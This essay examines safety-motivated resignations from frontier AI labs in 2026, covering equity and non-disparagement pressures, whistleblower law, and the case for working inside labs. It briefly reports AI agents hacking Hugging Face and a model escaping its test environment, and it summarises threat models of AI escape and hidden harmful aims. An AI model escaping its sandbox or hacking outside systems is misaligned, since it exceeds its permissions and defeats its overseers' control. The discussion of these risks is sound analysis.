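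Public resignations had become so familiar by the autumn that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, opened his October essay by admitting that what he was about to say had become "something of a cliché". He described himself as joining a parade of former colleagues. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quoted him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and thanked him warmly. Mowshowitz thought that if such essays had become a cliché, this counted against OpenAI.

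Jacob Coxon drew far more attention than any of them, and far more hostility. Others had already given similar warnings. As Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* pointed out, William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its ability to make responsible decisions about AGI. Sharma had warned of a world in peril seven months before Coxon. Yet Coxon's post got more than 170 million views and reached celebrities and television hosts who had ignored the others. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compared the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He wrote that the ground dried out in 2026 as the stakes rose, with events such as OpenAI's agents hacking the AI platform Hugging Face and the company's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations. Coxon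 was "totally unaware of what was going to come".

The attention made him a target for AI boosters who think the fears are overblown. According to a Wall Street Journal profile that ran in the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, they saw his exit as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Torres (2026), a critic with very different politics, made a related charge in *AI Safety, Explained*, describing "what appears to be a coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation. Torres blamed a cluster of movements that includes effective altruism and rationalism, and cited the Journal's reporting in support.

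The reporting supports part of this. Coxon told the newspaper that he decided on his own to leave, and only afterwards asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. The people he consulted soon passed his statements on to a wider audience. They included researchers at nonprofits that have warned of catastrophe for years, some of which have funders with ties to effective altruism. Their help in spreading the news is unsurprising, since they had long been trying to publicise the same danger. Nothing in the profile suggests that they arranged the resignation, although the main evidence that they didn't is Coxon's own word.

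In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz argued against the idea that the labs themselves were behind the publicity. If they were using extinction as a marketing story, he reasoned, they would not discourage their own employees from talking about it. He wrote that published interviews on the subject tend to feature former staff because current staff face pressure to keep quiet. This is a reasonable argument, but it does not address the claim that nonprofits organised the publicity.

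Both supporters and critics called Coxon a whistleblower. He rejected the label because he had revealed no company secrets and believed he was only saying in public what researchers say in private. He was readier to accept "doomer", provided it meant someone who thinks people will die unless the industry changes course. Becoming the face of a movement also meant inheriting its reputation, including for things that seem unrelated to AI safety. A week after having barely any online presence, he was explaining on X that he related to the rationalists but opposed some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism.

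Some opponents disagreed with Coxon without attacking his character. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage, but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

Coxon drew the sharpest ridicule over money. At Stanford University on 9 November, he called his remaining stake in OpenAI "blood money" but had not given it up, saying, "I like money, bro." After people mocked him on social media, he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP report in The Standard. The mockery had some basis, because he had condemned the money himself. It also suggests that the public sets a high standard for sincerity, since critics asked why he had kept his OpenAI shares even though he had already given up his unvested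 Anthropic shares.

AFP's reporter thought the intense media attention had taken a toll on Coxon, and noted that he occasionally stared into space. That impression came from one meeting and is weak evidence of lasting harm. Coxon said that he felt fine and that the state of the world frightened him more than the turbulence in his own life.

His standing also rose in many places. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, applauded his integrity and joked that he could have stayed rich for another month or two but had joined the plebs instead. He was a quiet researcher whom few people had heard of in August, but by November he was giving interviews to CNN and speaking at Stanford. Very few people who leave will get that kind of recognition in return, and most of those who resigned before him did not.

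### Lost colleagues and lost friends

People who resign lose daily contact with their colleagues, even when nobody quarrels. Robert O'Callahan quit Google after working on chips that would make AI much faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. In his farewell, which Mowshowitz quoted, he wrote that he had enjoyed the work and "loved the people".

Shaya Zarkesh wrote his account of leaving Anthropic as an open letter to his former colleagues. He still believed that the company had a sincere founding purpose and chose altruistic people, and he was confident that Amodei cared immensely about the world. But he argued that employees who think their company is the one most likely to do good can more easily justify compromises on safety that keep it at the frontier.

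Zarkesh recalled describing Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" while he still worked there, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*. He had not realised then that the company's distrust of other labs might be turning important partners into enemies. He had been frightened of OpenAI, which he thought was careless about some risks. He later decided that he had also been too prejudiced against Altman, and he urged his former colleagues to get out and talk to people elsewhere in the industry.

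Zarkesh's experience suggests that the divide between insiders and outsiders is only one of several social divides. Mowshowitz, an outsider, described something similar at Anthropic. He found its technical staff more serious about safety than people at other labs, but he also met a good deal of confidence that the company would muddle through because it was more competent than the "idiots" elsewhere. An employee who shares that attitude has a reason to distrust colleagues who move to OpenAI as well as those who leave the industry.

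Evidence of friendships ending over a resignation is much weaker. Neither O'Callahan's farewell nor Zarkesh's letter describes one. People who have lost a friend may not want to write about it, so this proves little, but most of the details that have come out concern friendships that survived a disagreement. While Coxon was still at OpenAI, a friend tried to persuade him to move out of pretraining, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world. Coxon stayed in pretraining, and the friend was still willing to talk to the Journal about him. Will DePue, a former colleague, described Coxon to the newspaper without bitterness as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns.

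Leavers and stayers often knew each other before either had a job in AI. Three of the six members of Coxon's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad went on to work at AI labs, including Joe Benton, who also left Anthropic. In London, Coxon went to rooftop parties with Logan Graham, who now leads Anthropic's testing of its models for threats to national security. These ties give people a reason to stay on speaking terms and would make a falling-out more painful.

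Some organisers are trying to keep the two sides talking. In October 2026, Dony Christie held a picnic in a San Francisco park. He chose the park because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he wondered why people at the labs could not simply meet there and work out a deal. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reported a couple of dozen guests from startups, large technology firms, research nonprofits and activist groups. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, shared a blanket with Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company. She said that safety was an engineering problem and he strongly disagreed, but both wanted the AI race to slow down, and he wanted it to stop. The afternoon was friendly enough, but everyone there had chosen to attend an event about slowing AI down.

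### The cost of staying

When employees of the leading labs publicly agreed with Coxon, many people asked why they had not left too. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* listed several of them with a sarcastic comment under each name. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Zeteo asked whether producing a plan for alignment was not his job. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, had written in a personal capacity, so Zeteo asked whether she bore any "personal" responsibility for the mess. Her colleague Drake Thomas had talked of burning his equity to improve humanity's chances, and Zeteo doubted he would once the company's shares were worth billions.

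Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had wondered aloud whether his post would get him into more trouble. Zeteo mocked him for worrying about that when human survival was at stake. An employee who speaks up may annoy the company and still gets ridiculed by its critics for working there, while a colleague who has the same fears but says nothing avoids both. Leaving might not have spared Kirsch the ridicule. Alex Turner had already left Google DeepMind, but Zeteo put him on the same list and jeered that he had never worked out how to stop the danger.

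Other critics go beyond ridicule. A reader of thezvi wrote that anyone working at the labs was by now "plainly evil", at least in utilitarian terms, and wanted activists to accept lab workers as the enemy and stop trying to persuade them. Another reader partly agreed but thought somebody had to keep doing research, because some reckless countries and organisations would always refuse to stop. The first comment is one person's view and doesn't show how many others share it.

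Alberto judged people's motives more generously but the result almost as harshly. He divided the staff of AI companies into people who build powerful AI because they love it and people who would rather do anything else but believe it will kill everyone unless they are involved. He thought that many in the second group eventually conclude they have been "useful idiots". He described each new lab as existing to stop an earlier one from winning, even though all of them agree that a race between distrustful companies would be the worst outcome. Effective altruists make the same joke about themselves, as in an April Fools' proposal that urged the worried staff of Anthropic to walk out and found yet another safety-minded lab. Whether it is wrong to keep working at such a company is a separate moral question, which a sincere person could answer incorrectly.

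Anthropic employees also face public pressure from protesters, many of whom share their fears. On a Saturday in March 2026, a group called Stop the AI Race rallied outside the company's headquarters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly earnest men, with signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". In November, protesters gathered there again to demand a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. Coxon, who had left the company ten weeks earlier, spoke at that protest. Reports of the two protests mention no harassment of staff.

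Violence so far has targeted one chief executive. Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a twenty-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto in his bag listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence and intimidation. Within two days, police also arrested two people over shots fired at the same house. They reportedly had no connection to the first man, and police released them while the investigation continued. These events have very likely made people at the labs uneasy, but the reported targets were executives, and there are no comparable reports of attacks on safety researchers.

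Employees who stay but want to dissent also worry about their employers and colleagues. Mowshowitz attributed the pressure on current staff mainly to workplace culture and only sometimes to a lack of permission, which he thought was a bigger obstacle at Anthropic than elsewhere. He did not document individual cases. In the discussion of Tegmark's camps, a participant who appeared to work at OpenAI disagreed with the 2025 statement but encouraged any colleague who supported it to sign. This person did not expect signing to harm anyone's career, and did not know of anyone who had suffered for signing an earlier petition in favour of California's SB 1047. Another participant replied that employees might worry more about a future climate than the current one.

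The fear of retaliation for signing is therefore better documented than any actual retaliation. It can keep people quiet even if it is mistaken, because each person has to guess what would happen to the first to speak. Tegmark suggested that employees write to him and promise to sign if five or ten others from their company did the same, so that nobody would have to go first. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not have that problem, since each was one name among hundreds.

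Some outsiders want staying to be uncomfortable because they think discomfort changes what companies do. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (December 2026), Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, called for staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out. He argued that companies respond to public criticism partly because they fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. In 2022, by contrast, Scott Alexander described a circle where people who feared AI were not even cold to friends who built it.

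Wiblin said the pressure also works because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing. His approach depends on their sincerity. A critic who thinks the safety staff are all fakes has no reason to appeal to their consciences, and the reader who called lab workers evil drew that conclusion.

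## Money, contracts and legal protection

A researcher who resigns from a frontier lab can lose far more than a salary. Staff at OpenAI often get most of their expected pay in company shares, according to a 2024 Vox report that North County Cruisers reposted. They tend to assume that shares they have earned are as safe as wages already paid. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI's exit paperwork let the company cancel those shares if a departing employee refused to give up the right to criticise it.

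### How shares tie an employee to a lab

A lab usually promises a new researcher shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, over several years. Companies typically hand over a first portion on the first vesting date and more at regular intervals for as long as the person stays. Anyone who leaves before the first date gets no shares. Coxon told Axios that at Anthropic this date comes after six months.

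Suppose a hypothetical grant of $4 million in shares vests evenly over four years, with the first vesting date at six months. An employee who quits after five months gets none of it. One who stays another month owns shares worth $500,000, and each further month adds about $83,000. If the company triples in value, so do the unvested shares, and each further month adds $250,000. A researcher who starts to worry about a lab's speed during a boom therefore gives up the most money by quitting.

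Shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash, because there is no public market for them. Employees mostly wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff at a set price. The company decides when to hold one and who may take part. If it excludes former employees, they can hold valuable shares and still be unable to pay a deposit on a house. In *OpenAI Exodus*, Mowshowitz therefore wanted OpenAI to promise in writing that current and former staff could sell in every future offer. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it would treat the two groups alike.

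A stock market listing weakens the company's hold on its shareholders because they can then sell without its help, usually after a waiting period of some months. But before the listing, employees have a strong reason to stay and vest as much as they can. In September 2026, Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* reported that Anthropic had filed confidential listing papers and that market estimates valued it at up to about $2 trillion. Altman said that OpenAI would not list that year, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety. OpenAI shareholders would therefore have to rely on private sales for longer.

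### What Coxon gave up

Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, so he lost his whole grant. Its dollar value is not public. Most of the grant would have taken years of further work to earn, but he could have collected the first portion by keeping quiet for two more months.

He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," in reply to people who suspect that talk of extinction is meant to advertise how powerful the products are. He also said the money barely figured in his decision, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

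That was easier for him to say than it would have been for many colleagues, because he still had equity from his earlier job at OpenAI. Later, in November, he promised to give that equity away. If he does, the resignation will have cost him his stakes in both companies, though he planned to lose only one when he quit.

Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock. They gave up future grants but kept what they had already earned. Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked losing shares that had already vested.

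### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company was asking departing employees to sign an agreement. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who exposed it, described its terms in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

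Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. He later explained, in an online discussion that simeon_c started to propose that funders of AI safety work reward Kokotajlo, that he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining but had taken on no new obligations on leaving. A confidentiality agreement covers a company's private information, while a non-disparagement agreement also bars criticism based on public information. Kokotajlo wanted to remain free to make that kind of criticism.

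Kokotajlo found the equity hard to value but put it at about 85% of his family's net worth "at least". Asked to clarify, he said the family had $15 left for every $85 it gave up. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the shares at nearly $2 million. If both figures are right, the family had roughly $350,000 without them. Kokotajlo told people not to worry because the family was doing fine.

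Some participants in the discussion did not believe at first that vested shares could be at stake. One wrote that the equity was probably unvested, which people lose by quitting anyway, or that the money was an ordinary severance payment. A correction later added to the comment called OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal". These participants followed the labs closely and knew many of their staff, yet the ban on mentioning the agreement had evidently kept them from learning about it.

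Vox published Piper's first report on 17 May 2024. A day later, Altman apologised in a public post. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign, but he conceded that the documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. He also said the company had been fixing its standard exit paperwork for about a month, and invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

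Altman said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. His signature made his explanation less convincing, though it does not prove that he had read the clause. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

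Kokotajlo seems to have kept his shares. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to the media coverage and think the law would have given him little help. He still took a real financial risk, because he refused to sign before the coverage, when he expected to lose the shares. Altman said that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's shares, but much of the clause's effect came from the threat of doing so, and former employees who signed had kept quiet.

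Kokotajlo was not sure the sacrifice had been worth it. He did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, and he was a little scared of media attention. Another participant asked whether he could have done more good by signing, keeping the money and giving it away. Someone replied that signing a lifelong promise not to criticise a leading lab should probably disqualify a person from leadership or policy jobs in AI safety, and that Kokotajlo was well suited to both. That argument looks stronger in hindsight, because he went into policy advocacy and openly criticised OpenAI that summer.

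People in the thread also disagreed about ordinary confidentiality agreements. One participant had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and did not feel they limited what he could say about other matters. Another had met many people who were so unsure what their agreements covered that they shared almost nothing about the company. Some wanted people in the field to list publicly every confidentiality agreement they had signed, so that others could tell when their silence was meaningful.

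Simeon_c hoped to repay part of Kokotajlo's loss so that the next person would find it easier to refuse. A commenter thought the money would do more good if spent on a lawsuit. A ruling that OpenAI could not take vested shares would protect every former employee, including those who would never hear about a compensation fund, and would keep the company from benefiting from its threat. Press coverage achieved most of this without a lawsuit, but it set no legal precedent, so staff at another company would have to rely on their own contracts and on press attention.

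### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their complaint went beyond the equity clause that OpenAI had just dropped. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

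"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" proposed four principles for AI companies to accept. A company would not ban criticism over risks or punish it by withholding money an employee had already earned. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would let current and former staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after the other routes had failed.

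The last principle requires the most from a company because it would leave employees to judge when the proper channels had failed. A company could reasonably fear that a frustrated employee would decide this too early. The signatories answered that nobody should need to go public once a trustworthy anonymous channel exists, and they accepted that people should not disclose confidential information unnecessarily.

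Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, among them Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. All four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed openly. This was less than two weeks after OpenAI promised to stop threatening people's equity, so the promise apparently had not made its staff feel safe.

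### Terms at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In July 2024 one of Anthropic's co-founders acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that it too had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, and in some contracts outside the United States, but said it had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had begun removing the clauses that June because they conflicted with its mission, and that it would not enforce the old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. That October, Anthropic wrote a similar commitment into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules.

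The change left confidentiality agreements alone. They were what kept Sharma from sharing the internal documents behind his resignation letter in 2026.

Less is public about the exit terms at Google DeepMind, and no threat to vested shares there has become public. Its staff also depend less on their employer to turn shares into cash, because Google's parent company is publicly traded. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of the lab's employees in Britain had agreed not to work for competitors for up to a year after leaving, while receiving full pay. Such a clause mainly hinders moves to other labs and might do little to stop someone from joining a nonprofit.

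### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws generally bar employers from punishing someone for disclosing certain kinds of information to certain people. They may not protect someone who warns about AI in general if no company has broken a law, the danger is too vague, or the warning went to the public instead of an official. Coxon, who rejects the word "whistleblower" and did not accuse Anthropic of specific misconduct, is a useful test case for these limits.

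The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues describe a patchwork of federal laws that cover particular kinds of wrongdoing and mostly do not cover warnings about AI. Most state laws protect only people who report legal violations, though New York's is broader. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who warned a government body that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, before one did in July 2026. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee.

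California went further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects staff who report that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues object to the high threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also protects staff who report violations of the act, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

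Coxon fears that AI could kill everyone, so his warning easily meets the act's threshold for the size of the harm, but he would have trouble meeting its other requirements. The act covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and he had worked on pretraining until he moved to safety research a week before he resigned. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but Coxon posted his warning publicly online.

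The proposed federal law, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover more people. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that their report was true. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Federal law has used the same phrase for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

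Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days, sue the employer in federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages. For a researcher who earns mostly in shares, the size of the award would depend largely on whether a court treated lost vesting as pay, which would be doubled, or as damages. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill offers no reward for coming forward, unlike the programme that pays people who report securities fraud.

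The bill would fit some past disputes well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says he wrote a memo about the company's poor security and shared it with the board after a major incident. By his account, summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the company then looked for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a leak of information that was not really confidential. This is only his side of the story, but the bill explicitly covers lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI and protects people who report them to someone at the company who can investigate.

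The bill would have done less for Kokotajlo. It says that no contract can waive the rights it creates, so he could have signed OpenAI's agreement and still safely reported a danger to Congress. But those rights cover only reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. OpenAI could still have demanded silence towards journalists and the public, which he had refused to promise for money.

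Coxon's posts would be unprotected for the same reason. If he had taken his fears to a senator first, he would have had a better claim under the federal bill than under SB 53, because the federal bill doesn't limit protection to certain job titles. He would still have needed to identify a specific danger and a failure to deal with it. The claim that "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" might be too general, but a report that the company had skipped a particular check on a particular model would probably qualify.

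None of this was law in late 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate's official record shows it was referred to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups later urged the health committee's chairman to support the bill. It also describes restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as discouraging disclosures. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

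That route stalled as well. A vote to begin debating the defence bill failed in July, and the Senate had still not taken it up by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. If Grassley's bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. It has sponsors in both parties, so the Democrats' victory in the November elections need not hurt its chances.

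A separate federal bill could weaken the protection that Californians already have. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 would replace state safety laws for frontier models, including California's, with national rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the bill's two authors has since been rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Whether SB 53's whistleblower sections survived would then depend on how the final text compared state and federal rules.

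The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. It does not cover warnings that the technology is dangerous even when nobody has broken the rules. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so neglecting that duty is itself a breach. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance when earlier reports to the authorities got no response or the danger is imminent. Neither SB 53 nor the American bill protects disclosures to the press. The directive would still not protect Coxon, because he complained about a race that the rules allow.

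Sayidali and colleagues recall that Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 crisis, and that regulators only later went after the agreements companies used to buy silence. They want Congress to act on AI before a disaster, because how labs keep insiders quiet is already documented. A law modelled on the current bill would most help employees who want to raise concerns and keep their jobs. It could not have restored the unvested shares of Coxon, who had already resigned.

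### Which way the money pushes

Critics of the labs say that equity biases the people who stay. An employee with millions of dollars in unvested equity gains from a high valuation and has a financial reason to be convinced by arguments for staying. The bias need not involve dishonesty. Someone who would quit a small nonprofit over a broken promise may decide, at a company about to go public, that another year of influence is worth a compromise. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether that decision reflects the bias or a sincere judgement that staying does more good.

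But some employees who stay at the labs say things that ought to cost them money. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10% unless governments regulate it more strongly or the labs slow down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. Well over a thousand lab employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and a coordinated slowdown would probably reduce the value of their shares. Employees' requests that governments restrain their own employer are hard to reconcile with the suspicion that frightening predictions are marketing.

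Leaving can also be profitable. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI and got large stakes in a company that may be worth $2 trillion. After his dismissal, Aschenbrenner wrote a widely read series of essays and then started an investment fund that bets on AI progress. People who resign publicly without starting a company can still gain an audience, speaking invitations and job offers from those who admire the decision. Someone who expected such rewards might exaggerate a quarrel with an employer or describe an ordinary career move as a matter of conscience.

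People's expectations when they acted are better evidence of their motives than how things turned out. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth and was nervous about publicity, so neither money nor fame explains his refusal well. Coxon could not have counted on an audience of more than a hundred million when he gave up his Anthropic grant, and he was criticising OpenAI while he still owned part of it. Personal gain is most plausible as a motive when someone leaves with vested shares to start a competing lab, but people who do this do not meet the strict definition of leaving over safety.

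Costs like these make a warning more believable, but a sincere person can still be wrong about the danger. Outsiders can also easily misjudge these costs. Zarkesh got much less attention than Coxon, and no newspaper reported that he had given up a fortune. But he had been at Anthropic for nearly two years, well past the first vesting date, so he probably still owned shares when he published his letter and would have lost money if it harmed the company.

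## The case for working inside

Employees with unvested shares have a financial reason to like the argument for staying at a lab, but the argument may still be right. It usually rests on five premises:

- Some company will probably build very powerful AI whether or not any one person helps.
- Decisions inside the labs affect how dangerous that AI turns out to be.
- Safety-minded employees can change those decisions, or can do research there that they could not do elsewhere.
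- Whoever took the job instead would do less for safety.
- The harm a person does by helping the company is smaller than the good.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that decisions inside the labs matter. Protesters gather outside Anthropic's offices because they think so too. People disagree about the other four.

### Whether one person's refusal changes anything

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks AI companies would carry on largely as before if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from them. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he would expect "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because other people would take up the investment and much of the talent. He thought that if Anthropic alone dropped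 out, its rivals would be delighted and find it easier to recruit.

Karnofsky was answering a moral objection. Many people see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off holding back but each competitor gains by racing. On that view, anyone who joins in is part of the problem. Karnofsky accepts the principle but thinks it does not apply here, because too many competitors either do not believe in the danger or do not mind it, so his holding back would not lead them to do the same.

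Karnofsky's account looks a little less convincing than it did in 2025. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 want a coordinated slowdown, although most have no say over how fast their company moves. Karnofsky also concedes that he would like AI to move more slowly, all else equal, and that he sees no way to get the risk really low unless governments make everyone follow the same rules.

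An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, builds on that last point. It always advises engineers against taking a job at an AI lab, and it calls dismissing a global halt as impossible "foolish and self-defeating", since many policymakers are privately worried, the American public largely supports regulation, and a crisis can change policy quickly. This doesn't refute the narrow claim that one engineer's refusal won't stop the labs, but an engineer who accepts that claim might still do more to slow AI down by working on policy than by joining a lab.

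### What an employee can do there

80,000 Hours' careers guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists the practical advantages of a lab job. A safety researcher may have access to stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than anyone outside. People who write a company's safety policies work alongside those who must follow them. Some jobs may do good even if the company makes the world more dangerous overall. The guide gives the example of security, since thieves who steal a powerful model are unlikely to be more careful with it than its makers.

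The guide gives less weight to influencing a company's culture, which it treats as a bonus, and advises against taking a job mainly for that reason. It also warns that colleagues are far more willing to listen to criticism from someone who is very good at the job, so anyone hoping to change the culture should spend almost all of the working day on ordinary work.

Karnofsky's case depends less on changing people's attitudes. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that a company at the frontier can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. It can also try out policies that regulators might later require, and collect evidence about what the most advanced AI can do. He thinks a company can get a large safety benefit while slowing down very little. If so, safety staff don't need their employer to make great sacrifices. Whether rivals have copied such measures can be checked against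 the record of what labs have done.

Some people want careful employees inside labs mainly so that somebody can sound the alarm. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is sympathetic to this idea but gives three reasons to doubt it. Labs fear leaks and will probably keep the most important information from new recruits. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, and may wait too long for the right moment. There may also never be a clear moment, because politicians can be unmoved by evidence that alarms experts. The first reason is a much better argument against joining now than against staying, since a senior researcher who leaves gives up access that a newcomer would need years to get.

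### Ten people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris put a number on the argument about influence in *Ten people on the inside*, published on 28 January 2025. He developed many of its ideas with Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague at Redwood Research. They wanted people to plan for a company that does not take safety seriously, because they thought too many plans assumed a responsible company with a comfortable lead.

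Shlegeris imagines developers with different levels of caution. The most careful wants less than a 1% chance of its AI escaping in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AI tries pretty hard to escape. He doubts that competition will let anybody be so cautious. A reasonable company in a huge rush would do worse, and an unreasonable one in the same rush would do worse still, because it would be bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. In his bleakest case, a developer fighting a war for survival considers losing control to its AI no worse than losing to the enemy.

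*Ten people on the inside* is about the company that is both rushed and unreasonable. Its leaders occasionally talk about the risks of AGI but do not take seriously the idea that their systems might develop harmful aims, especially hidden ones. Ten employees do take it seriously. They have to be careful, because they have little political capital and keep their jobs only as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. Anything they introduce must take few resources and must not interfere with anyone else's work, or their colleagues will undo it. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power, and he also assumes a start-up culture in which employees who want to do something can mostly just do it.

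He thinks the ten could still achieve quite a lot. They could gather concrete evidence of danger, which might make the company more willing to act. They could also introduce precautions that make a disaster less likely and work towards an AI system that people could reasonably trust with later decisions. "Ten is much better than zero," he wrote, and if the ten were really thoughtful they could substantially reduce the risk from their company.

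Shlegeris thinks that how worried employees should divide their time depends on the competition. If one irresponsible company is far ahead, more careful companies should perhaps concentrate on research that the ten worried employees at the leader can use. If several companies are level and only some are careless, the ten should concentrate on stopping their own employer from causing a catastrophe and leave public-good research to people elsewhere. In both cases he expects most worried people to be outside the company, and he wants them to supply the ten with ready-made help. His essay is therefore partly an argument for outside jobs, including those at his own organisation.

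The argument for working inside a company depends on how many safety staff it already has. The first few can introduce precautions that nobody else there would bother with, while the five-hundredth mostly adds to what colleagues are already doing. Shlegeris said in the discussion that he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He made an exception of Anthropic, where many people would try to introduce sensible precautions anyway. Someone might still join Anthropic to do research that other companies could use.

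This makes the advice rather uncomfortable to follow. Worried researchers would have to work at the companies they trust and enjoy least, because one more careful person matters most there. Many of them prefer the company where, on Shlegeris's reasoning, another employee does least to get precautions adopted.

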